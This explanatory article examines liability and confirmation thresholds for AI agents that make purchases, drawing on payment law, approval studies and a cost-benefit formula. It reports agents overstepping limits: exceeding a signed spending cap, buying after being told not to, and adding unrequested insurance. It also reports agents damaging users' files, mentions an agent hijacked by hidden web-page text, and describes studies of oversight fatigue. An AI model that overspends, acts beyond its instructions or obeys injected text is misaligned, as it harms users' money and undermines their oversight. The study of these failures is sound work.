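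It is less clear who bears the loss if a criminal hijacks the agent with hidden text on a web page. The parent did not ask for the gift cards, but the agent that bought them had permission to shop. A bank could treat this as theft or as a mistake by the parent's own software.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would make banks refund consumers deceived by criminals who pose as their bank. If a criminal deceives only the agent, a bank could argue that this right does not apply because the consumer was not deceived.

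### The agent exceeds its signed limit

Suppose a user signs a mandate with a $200 limit for a pair of trainers, and the agent pays $260. This could happen if the agent uses a payment method where nobody checks the mandate, such as a card saved in the shop's account.

In the EU and UK, the user can claim that the payment was unauthorised because they consented to spend no more than $200. The claim is strongest if the issuer received the limit and let the payment through anyway. If the limit existed only in the agent's settings, the issuer saw a valid payment token and could argue that the user had given the agent general permission to spend.

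Consent must also take the form that the payer and their provider agreed. According to Ashurst, a customer's agreement with a shop or another company that an agent may use the card may therefore not be enough. That could help the user, because the issuer may never have agreed to accept an agent's signature as consent. But Ashurst says it is unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate.

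A US debit card user is in a weaker position. Under Regulation E, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. The official commentary adds that a customer is fully liable if a relative or colleague spends more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

An agent fits this rule awkwardly, because a "person" in Regulation E is a human or an organisation:

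- **If the developer is the person who made the transfer,** the bank can say that the customer gave the developer access and must bear the loss.
- **If nobody but the customer counts as a person here,** the bank can say that the customer made the transfer using software. An unauthorised transfer has to come from somebody else.
- **If the developer is the person but never received the card or login,** only a restricted token, the customer can say that the exception does not apply and the bank has to pay.

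The last argument would be expensive for banks. Lande (2026), a lawyer writing about Regulation E, warns that agents could greatly increase banks' liability. No court had ruled on the exception as of April 2026, according to State of AI, an online research briefing.

Regulation Z uses a different test for credit cards. The cardholder is liable if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder gave others good reason to believe that permission existed. A shop that received a valid token for $260 has a fair argument that it had such a reason. To avoid liability, the cardholder must also have received no benefit from the purchase, which is hard to argue if they kept the trainers.

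### The agent misreads the instruction

The family's flights for the wrong weekend cost less than the limit, and the airline supplied them as ordered. Consent in payment law concerns the amount and the payee, and the family had allowed the agent to pay an airline within its budget. This weakens any argument that the family consented only to flights for the right weekend. If the payment was authorised, the bank has no duty to refund it, and Article 74(2) does not apply even if nobody checked anything.

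The comparison with banking fails here because the developer decided that the agent could buy without asking, but the family pays for the mistake.

The EU directive does give payers one right over payments they authorised. If a payment is initiated by or through the merchant, and the authorisation did not fix the exact amount, the payer has eight weeks to claim back a sum higher than they could reasonably have expected, judged partly by their past spending. A household that normally spends €60 on groceries could try this after a €120 order. The merchant or issuer might reply that the agent signed for exactly €120, in which case the right might not apply. The family with the wrong-weekend flights couldn't use it, because those flights cost about as much as the right ones.

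Consumer law may help more than payment law. Buyers in the EU and UK can generally cancel an online order for goods within 14 days without giving a reason, so a family could return an unwanted car seat even if the agent had permission to buy it. The right does not cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so the buyer must rely on the shop's returns policy.

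A user could also claim against the developer. UK law requires companies to provide services with reasonable care and skill. But a single wrong booking does not prove a lack of care, and going to court over an $1,800 flight would be a lot of trouble for one family.

### Disputing the purchase

Cardholders can ask their issuer to reverse a charge under the card networks' dispute rules. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived, goods that were faulty or not as described, duplicate charges and charges after a cancellation. A cardholder could dispute a second $60 bill for the same groceries as a duplicate charge, but none of these grounds covers a catering-size tin of coffee that the shop described accurately and delivered on time.

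Agents' purchases mostly fall under the same rules as people's. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reviewed those of Visa, OpenAI, Stripe, PayPal and two other companies. It found that disputes over agents' purchases fall under terms designed for human purchases, which don't clearly divide liability between the AI provider, the network and the issuer.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. For example, Regulation Z lets a credit card holder dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E has no such provision, so debit card users depend on the card network's rules in such disputes.

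ChatGPT Wallet accepts credit cards but not debit cards, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), so its users get the federal protections for credit cards, which are stronger than those for debit cards. OpenAI says users also keep their card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example. Shops handle returns, and card issuers handle disputes.

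OpenAI accepts little responsibility. Its *Service terms*, updated on the day the wallet launched, make users responsible for its agents' actions and transactions. The terms require users to give "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider. Separate terms also apply to the wallet.

When an agent misreads an instruction, the user has no clear route to a refund. OpenAI's terms direct the user to the issuer, the issuer finds that the user authorised the payment, and the shop points out that it delivered what the agent ordered.

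Even a successful claim against OpenAI might not cover the loss. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* reports that OpenAI's terms of use cap its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid the company in the past 12 months, whichever is greater. A user who had paid $1,200 could not recover the full price of an $1,800 flight unless consumer law overrode the cap.

The wallet's users approve every purchase, which weakens any later claim that they did not authorise the payment. A confirmation request therefore protects the developer as well as the user, even if the user doesn't read it.

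### What a signed record can prove

A signed mandate is most useful when the agent has exceeded its limit. If the user signed for $200 and the agent signed for $260, anyone with the public keys can see the difference. Without the mandate, the user would have to prove what they told the agent, and the developer may have the only record of that conversation.

A valid signature is weaker evidence of the owner's consent when a thief may have made the payment, because it shows only that somebody used the key, and a thief with an unlocked phone can use it as well as the owner can. EU law treats a bank's records with similar caution. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Even then, the record of the card's use does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

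Records held by several companies can also be accurate without establishing who should bear the loss. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop's record shows an order from the user's account, the payment service's record shows the charge, and the AI provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, but nothing connects the charge to that instruction.

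This can happen when the user connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier. The shop receives an access token that is still valid, but the instruction not to buy stays with the AI provider.

Luitel says a complete record would need a link between the user's account, the agent and the task; limits for that task; a way to follow the transaction from one company to the next; a check before each action; and protection against undetected changes. In the shirt case, the AI provider would turn the request into limits such as "search for 15 minutes" and "no purchase", and the user would approve them before the agent started.

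Such a record would settle the dispute over the shirt, because "no purchase" is easy to check, but other instructions are harder to check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to book a trip to Miami and order "that fancy carry-on bag I was looking at the other day". If the traveller had looked at two bags, an exact record of the request would not show which one they meant. Wagman adds that a signature can't prove that the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives, such as a commission from the seller.

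A mandate can count against the user. If the agent misunderstands the dates, drafts a mandate for the wrong weekend and gets a parent to approve it, the signed record shows that the family asked for the wrong weekend. Only the original conversation would show the agent's mistake. Because the developer controls that evidence, it should have to keep the conversation and give the user a copy.

### What officials have said

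No government has yet settled who bears the loss when an agent pays without asking the user. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* finds no specific UK guidance on liability when an agent initiates a payment. It mentions over-ordering, paying the wrong merchant and misinterpreting instructions as likely sources of dispute.

As of April, State of AI had found no formal guidance from the main US federal consumer regulators, or from the attorneys general of California and New York, on unintended purchases by agents. In June, New York's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, indicated that her department was working out how its existing consumer protections should apply, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. The clearest position so far is one New York enforcement attorney's view,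 which has no legal force. The attorney told the conference panel covered by PYMNTS in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. As Luitel describes it, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. It would not expressly require records that connect the AI provider, the shop and the payment service, so it might not resolve the dispute over the shirt.

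### Who should pay

The nearest equivalent to the banking rule would make the developer refund any unwanted purchase that its agent made without asking. The developer would then have a reason to set the threshold carefully, but also a reason to ask about every purchase, since the user would bear the loss on any purchase they approved. Some users would also claim that the agent had misread them when they had only changed their minds.

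The New York attorney's version is easier to apply, because a $260 payment plainly exceeds a $200 limit. But it doesn't cover the wrong-weekend flights unless "instructions" includes what the user meant.

Making the bank pay would be simplest for the customer, who already knows where to complain. The UK has had a similar rule since 2024 for people tricked into sending bank transfers to criminals, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. Those firms can at least look for signs of a scam, but an issuer can't tell that the family wanted a different weekend, so its cheapest protection would be to refuse all payments from agents.

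Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. She cites the card industry's move to chips, when the networks made the party that had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit losses. That rule was easy to apply because a shop either had a chip reader or didn't. There is no such test for a misread instruction, since the user might have been vague, the model might have misread a clear request, or the airline's agent might have hidden a term. Working out who could have prevented the error most cheaply could cost more than the flight. A rule could use simpler tests, such as whether the user's agent compared the dates on the ticket with those in the request.

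She also points to product liability, which divides responsibility for defects along the supply chain. The EU's revised product liability rules include software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss, so a user could not claim under them for a mistaken booking.

Lawyers could instead treat the software like a human agent, whose actions within its authority bind the person it acts for. This rule is familiar and protects shops. But a person can sue a human agent who bungles a purchase, while PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that US law can't hold software responsible. Unless the developer is liable in the software's place, the user is bound by its authorized purchases but has no agent to sue over its mistakes.

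Contracts can divide the loss without new legislation. Solicitors Journal recommends that companies agree how to share losses from agents' errors, with indemnities and service standards that reflect how the model behaves. That could work between a bank and a developer, but a consumer can only accept the developer's terms or decline them. Wagman expects private standards to be weak on liability because every company that helps write them would prefer the loss to fall on somebody else.

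Her other proposal is a duty of loyalty, which would require agents to serve their users' interests and disclose paid influence. This would help a user whose agent chose a worse hotel because the hotel paid the agent's developer, but not a family whose agent mixed up two weekends.

A limited guarantee might avoid some of these objections. A developer that lets its agent spend $50 without asking could promise to refund any unconfirmed purchase that the user rejects within a week and can't return, up to a fixed number of claims a year. The developer would know its maximum loss per user and would pay more if it raised the threshold too far. The limit on claims would discourage abuse, but it would leave some losses uncovered for the users whose agents make the most mistakes.

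## Weighing the cost of asking against the loss avoided

An agent should ask before a purchase if the loss that asking is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the interruption. The comparison is the same whether the user bears the loss or the developer has promised a refund. It is also a better starting point for a household than an arbitrary acceptable loss per purchase, such as 15 cents.

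### A rule for when to ask

The calculation needs five numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the user doesn't want the purchase
- *d*, the chance that the user notices this when asked, and refuses
- *r*, the share of the price that the user could get back afterwards
- *A*, the amount of the purchase
- *c*, the cost of interrupting the user

If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *A*. Asking prevents the fraction *d* of that loss, so the agent should ask when

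*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *A* > *c*

Dividing both sides by everything except the amount gives the confirmation threshold:

*A* > *c* / (*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*))

The inputs below are illustrative.

| Cost of asking | Chance unwanted | Chance noticed | Share recoverable | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.5 | $167 |
| $0.50 | 5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | $33 |
| $0.50 | 1% | 0.6 | 0 | $83 |

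To check the top row, suppose the agent asks about 1,000 purchases of $167 each. Asking costs $500. Ten purchases are unwanted, and the user catches six of them, each time saving $83 that could not have been recovered. The total saved is about $500, so asking roughly breaks even at $167.

The share of the price a user can recover depends partly on the price itself. Suppose returning a parcel takes 15 minutes and the user values their time at $20 an hour. The return uses $5 worth of time, so the user recovers 75% of the price of a $20 item and has no reason to return a $4 one. For flights, the share can be negative, as it was for the family that booked the wrong weekend and had to pay a higher fare for the right one.

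### What an interruption costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person supervising several agents and separates the cost of notifying that person from the costs of answering and delay. If an agent finds the answer itself and withdraws its question, only the notification cost applies. For purchases, delay can be the largest cost. A grocery order can usually wait until the evening, but a fare may go up by $40 while the request sits unread.

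The Paypers reports that, when Europe was introducing strong customer authentication, the consultancy CMSPI found that the check added between 60 seconds and two minutes to online checkout. At $20 an hour, that time is worth 33 to 67 cents, so 50 cents is a fair rough estimate of the cost of a slow check.

A simple approval is much quicker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each. At 4 cents per request, the $167 threshold would fall to about $15. But these participants were already at the screen waiting for the next request, and a parent who leaves the dinner table to check a basket loses more than 8 seconds.

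Checkout studies also measure how many purchases fail. CMSPI found that shoppers abandoned 25% of payments that went through the newer version of 3-D Secure, compared with under 10% without it. EMA (2022), a trade association for electronic money firms, cites card network data showing that about 22% of browser payments and up to 53% of in-app payments failed to complete the issuer's extra check in the first half of 2021. The Paypers describes later company data from 37 countries, in which the average success rate of 3-D Secure was 79%, with 82% in Europe and 61% in North America.

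These figures overstate the cost of asking because they include checks that failed due to thieves or technical faults, as well as those that shoppers lost patience with. The cost also depends a lot on how well the check works. *The conversion paradox*, by Stripe employees Batra and Blujdea, analyses payments that Stripe handled and reports that French issuers demanded a check about twice as often as issuers elsewhere in the EEA, yet French shoppers still completed a high share of purchases. In Japan, which made 3-D Secure mandatory in April 2025, businesses averaged a 93% completion rate, though 60% of the payments sent through the system needed no action from the shopper.

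Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026) includes a case that comes closer to measuring the effect of the check itself. A clothing retailer raised the share of its payments exempt from authentication from 2.5% to 93%, and completed purchases rose by only 1.7%. If the check had been driving away a quarter of shoppers, removing it should have raised purchases far more. Forter sells fraud prevention and presumably chose a retailer that had done well, so the small gain is stronger evidence against an effect that large.

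Surveys can make the problem sound larger. Enterprise Times (2026) reports data from the card technology company Marqeta in which four in ten UK shoppers abandon a purchase they intended to make. That figure counts shoppers, so it can't be used to work out the share of payments lost, since someone who gave up on one purchase in a hundred could be among the four in ten.

An early question can save time as well as money. Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared the time a user spends confirming an agent's steps with the time spent finding a mistake, correcting it and redoing the work. They placed confirmations where they expected them to save the most time and tested this with 48 people. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the new arrangement. A travel-booking agent could similarly confirm the weekend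 before it compares 40 flights, so that it doesn't have to repeat the comparison if the dates are wrong.

### How often people catch a bad request

The chance that a user notices a mistake is the most uncertain input, and it may be far below 0.6. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

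Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to show that people perform badly. The testers were also working on other people's code, and a household may read a request about its own money more carefully. "$120, groceries" is also easier to understand than a line of code. But the experiment did reproduce the difficulty that nearly every request in real approvals is fine.

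*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from changing what people saw. Eighty volunteers were each asked to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it asks to send contains the full invoices. The recipient and file name both look normal.

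Participants who saw a conventional prompt, which described only the next step, refused 45% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and refused 57%. A third group, which also saw the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, refused 68%. The last group saw the same facts plus a sentence explaining what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from the raw invoices, and refused 76%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but the improvement over the conventional prompt was large.

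In the study of user-written permission rules, the agent tried to add $12 travel insurance and buy a $25 airport lounge pass, neither of which was part of the task. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 65% refused the insurance and 68% refused the pass. Some who approved these purchases may have been happy to have them.

The table shows how much these differences matter if asking costs 50 cents, 1% of purchases are unwanted and users can recover half the price.

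| Request | Share who refused | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command, early in a session (Anthropic) | about 17% | $588 |
| Dangerous command, after 50 or more requests (Anthropic) | about 5% | $2,000 |
| Unsafe action, conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | $222 |
| Unsafe action, with its effect explained (Hossain and colleagues) | 76% | $132 |
| Unrequested $12 insurance (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) | 65% | $155 |

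Less attentive users should have a higher threshold, because a confirmation request they will probably approve without checking isn't worth making unless a lot of money is at stake. A $2,000 threshold doesn't make smaller purchases safe, so a household whose members approve everything needs a spending cap or some other check.

A screen that helps people catch more mistakes also takes longer to read. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the explanation. At $20 an hour, the extra time costs about 9 cents. With the same 1% error rate and 50% recovery, catching the additional mistakes saves more than 9 cents on average once the purchase exceeds about $61. An agent could therefore show a short request for a $50 order and a fuller one for a $500 order.

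Participants in the same study also turned down 8% of the safe requests with the conventional prompt and 14% with the explanation. If only 1% of an agent's purchases are unwanted, users with a 14% refusal rate would block about 18 good purchases for each bad one they stopped. The real refusal rate should be lower, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants reason to be suspicious. To account for mistaken refusals, the formula can add their cost to the cost of asking. If each one takes $2 of effort to put right, a 14% rate adds 28 cents and raises the $167 threshold to about $260.

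### More questions, fewer mistakes caught

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but it can fall as the agent asks more often. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A lower threshold means more requests, so it can reduce the money they save.

Suppose an office agent makes 100 purchases a day, 90 for $20 and ten for $200, and none are refundable. On average, 1% of the money is spent on things the office doesn't want. Suppose also that the manager catches 17% of mistakes when asked ten times a day, and 5% when asked 100 times. Each request takes 16 seconds of the manager's time, which costs about 9 cents.

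| Threshold | Requests a day | Unwanted spending shown to the manager | Loss prevented | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | $20 | $3.40 | $0.90 |
| $10 | 100 | $38 | $1.90 | $9.00 |

With the lower threshold, the manager is asked to approve almost twice as much unwanted spending but prevents only slightly more than half as much loss. The extra questions about $20 purchases tire the manager, who then checks the $200 purchases less carefully. An extra question should therefore prevent enough loss to outweigh both the effort of answering it and the mistakes it causes the user to miss elsewhere.

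Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents share one person, no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately can always choose the best one to answer next, because the right choice depends on everything else that is waiting. Their own method, which considers agents in pairs, cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. They assumed that the person always answers correctly, so their model leaves out fatigue. Fatigue would make coordination between a household's agents even more valuable.

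However, reducing the number of requests evidently doesn't guarantee that people read the rest. In the study of user-written rules, people who saw all 18 requests blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. A second group saw only ten requests each, because software filtered out some safe actions, and blocked 54%. A third group wrote its own rules, saw about 11 requests each and blocked 40%. But 18 requests in a couple of minutes may be too few to cause fatigue, and the researcher recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison isn't fully random.

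People who get tired of questions can also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what would happen to the files. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. For these users *d* is zero, so a low threshold can protect people less than a high one if it leads them to turn the questions off.

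The kind of question matters too. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may need more changes. A household might give more thought to one shopping list on Thursday than to nine separate requests on Friday.

Anthropic's classifier, a program that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. If a similar check on purchases cost one cent and caught 89% of mistakes, it would be worth running on any purchase above $2.25. That catch rate is optimistic, because a dangerous command is dangerous for everyone, but whether a catering-size tin of coffee is a mistake depends on what the household wanted.

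### How much people want to be asked

The clearest direct evidence on spending comes from the 35 people who wrote rules for an agent in advance. For the category "spend money" they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 31 chose "ask". They couldn't specify an amount, so their answers don't show whether they would have allowed a $5 purchase without being asked.

Attest's *Tap or Cap?*, which surveyed 500 UK adults about removing the £100 limit on contactless cards, offers a rough comparison. The most popular option, chosen by 51%, was to let individuals set their own limit. Only 20% opposed removing the limit, but 61% worried cards would become more valuable to steal. Half wanted personal limits as a safeguard, and 49% wanted instant notifications.

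When the FCA asked for views on the same limit, 78% of the consumers who replied wanted no change, according to Finextra. The difference is probably largely due to who answered, since people who write to a regulator about contactless limits are unlikely to be typical. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, told the FCA that raising the limit would bring little economic benefit and a significantly higher risk of fraud.

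A contactless limit protects people from thieves, so these answers can't be used to set an agent's threshold. Someone might be comfortable with a £100 tap they make themselves and still want to approve every £10 purchase by an agent. Enterprise Times reports that some shoppers in Marqeta's data rejected every proposed use of AI in payments, so an agent shouldn't make purchases for them at all.

People may behave differently from how they answer surveys. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. This growth could reflect increasing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A user's constant approval therefore might not be a good reason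 for an agent to raise its own threshold.

### Whether an agent can earn a higher threshold

Payment providers qualify for higher exemption limits by keeping their fraud below the reference rates. The argument for borrowing from banking rests on the assumption that agents could qualify for higher thresholds in the same way, through low measured error rates. In the formula, cutting an agent's rate of unwanted purchases from 5% to 1% raises its threshold from $33 to $167. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend basing spending authority on each model's measured performance and checking receipts and prices before payment.

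Even an error-free result on a small test justifies only a low confirmation threshold. Three models in the benchmark made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks, but a model with a true error rate of 3.75% could plausibly do the same by luck. At that rate, the threshold is $44. Higher thresholds need evidence from many more purchases, preferably real ones.

The measure closest to the banks' fraud rate would be the value of unconfirmed purchases that users didn't want, divided by the value of all unconfirmed purchases. Each kind of purchase needs its own rate, because with a single overall rate an agent could earn a higher limit for flights by making many routine grocery purchases. An overall rate can also mislead when comparing agents. Chen and colleagues estimate that Claude Fable 5.2 wasted a smaller share of its spending than Claude Opus 5.5 on both parts of the benchmark, payment tasks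 (2.7% against 3.6%) and research questions (39.2% against 48.8%). Opus still had the lower overall rate, because a smaller share of its spending went on research, where waste was high.

Fraud is fairly easy to count. UK Finance puts contactless fraud at about 1.3p for every £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud, according to Finextra. Whether the cardholder made a payment is usually a matter of fact, and cardholders have a reason to report theft because they normally get the money back. A user who dislikes an agent's purchase has much less reason to report it, since the bank will probably refuse a refund.

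"Unwanted" is also vaguer than "stolen". About a third of the people who were asked to confirm every action approved travel insurance that nobody had requested. If an agent bought this insurance without asking, that would be an error judged by what the user requested, but perhaps not by what the user would have accepted. Returns don't reliably show the agent's errors either, because a user may change their mind about a coat the agent chose correctly, or keep the wrong coffee.

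Estimates of unauthorised spending can differ widely, even when a court and a regulator are involved. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2014 because children could make in-game purchases without their parents' consent. Digital Trends reports that the FTC estimated 42% of about $86 million in purchases lacked consent, and that Amazon called the figures "fundamentally flawed". Fortune (2016) gives the whole $86 million as the estimate of unauthorised charges.

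The FTC asked for $26.5 million in damages. The judge thought this was too high, and agreed with Amazon that the calculation might have included failed password attempts that had nothing to do with children's purchases. He ordered Amazon to tell parents that they might be owed a refund and let them claim it, without settling on a better estimate himself. Amazon's records listed every charge but not whether a parent had agreed to it.

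Users' refusals are also a poor measure. If people catch 45% of unwanted purchases and mistakenly refuse 8% of good ones, as with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt, an agent with a 1% error rate will have about 8.7% of its purchases refused, and one with a 5% error rate will have about 10.2% refused. Their refusal rates are almost the same, even though the formula gives the better agent a threshold five times as high.

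A developer could do better by asking users why they refused, with choices such as "wrong item" and "changed my mind". The developer would also need to know how many mistakes users miss. With users' consent, it could occasionally add a deliberate error to a basket and cancel the order if they approved it. Anthropic's testers similarly saw dangerous commands that never ran.

Suppose the agent asks about 1,000 purchases chosen at random and users refuse six because the item is wrong. If users catch 60% of the deliberate errors, the agent probably made about ten mistakes, a rate of 1%. If they catch 17%, it probably made about 35, a rate of 3.5%. Without the deliberate errors, the developer couldn't tell these two cases apart and might report a rate of 0.6%.

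No company is ideally placed to count an agent's errors. The developer knows what the user asked for, but it benefits from reporting a low error rate. A shop sees only its own returns, and an issuer sees only disputes. An independent auditor could check a random sample of conversations and baskets, though users would have to agree to let a stranger read them.

A low measured error rate could therefore justify a higher threshold for an agent, but only if somebody regularly asks users about a random sample of its purchases. Complaints, returns and approval rates would be easier for the developer to collect, but any of them could make a careless agent look good.

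### Rules based on refunds, payees and novelty

The amount is only one part of the formula. Whether the user can get a refund affects *r*, while an unfamiliar seller or product raises *p*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility, cost and novelty among the reasons for an agent to ask, along with low confidence in what the user meant and effects on other people. A hotel room with free cancellation is much easier to undo than a non-refundable flight, but the guide classes every purchase as irreversible and says that such actions always need approval, which would bring the threshold back to zero.

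The table compares the formula with a $100 threshold. It assumes that asking costs 50 cents and that users notice 60% of mistakes. The other numbers are invented.

| Purchase | Chance unwanted | Share recoverable | Loss prevented by asking | Ask, by the formula? | Ask, with a $100 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 groceries from the usual shop | 0.5% | 50% | $0.09 | No | No |
| $40 order from a new seller | 5% | 50% | $0.60 | Yes | No |
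| $90 non-refundable train ticket | 2% | 0% | $1.08 | Yes | No |
| $300 hotel with free cancellation | 2% | 95% | $0.18 | No | Yes |

In this example, the $100 threshold makes the agent ask only about the hotel, which the user could cancel anyway. Lowering it to $30 would add questions about the new seller and the train ticket, but also about the groceries every week. A rule to ask about new sellers and non-refundable purchases would cover the two purchases worth asking about without using an amount.

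With software, the participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* already consider what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. The study suggests that permission requests should show this information. A shopping request could put "free cancellation until 6 June" or "no refunds" next to the price.

Each of these rules has a weakness. A rule about refunds requires the agent to read the terms correctly, and a seller may promise refunds and then make them hard to get. A rule about new sellers produces many questions in the first few weeks and few after that, which should help users stay attentive, but it doesn't catch a duplicate order from a shop the user already buys from. A rule about amounts is crude, but an issuer can enforce it without knowing anything else about the purchase, and users can easily predict when the agent will ask.

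In March 2012 Amazon began to require a password for in-app charges of $20 or more, but smaller charges that together came to more than $20 still didn't need one. It later added other conditions, such as a second purchase within five minutes of the first. The court called these "somewhat unpredictable password prompt formulas", according to the FTC's account of the ruling. It thought that a clear request for permission at the start could have informed parents better and interrupted them less.

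Updating *p* and *r* for every purchase could be just as puzzling. A developer could instead use the formula to choose a few rules that a person can remember, such as "ask about new sellers, anything I can't return, and anything over $150".

*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed system for controlling agents' payments, combines rules in this way. An agent can pay without asking only if the payment passes every check in one of the user's policies. The checks include the amount, the payee, the time of day, the remaining budget and, if the user wants, whether this is the first payment under the policy. A household could have one policy with a $200 limit for its grocer and another with a $50 limit for everyone else. The most permissive policy that covers a payment determines the outcome, so one carelessly written policy can override several strict ones.

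Wang counts the requests that reach the user as a burden, not as protection. If the user approves everything without looking, the system stops only the payments that it blocks by itself. It has no defence yet against someone who sends 50 requests in half an hour to wear the user down. Its target is to block or query at most 5% of legitimate payments, but Wang has not published test results. If a household's agent makes ten purchases a week, meeting that target would mean about one unnecessary question a fortnight.
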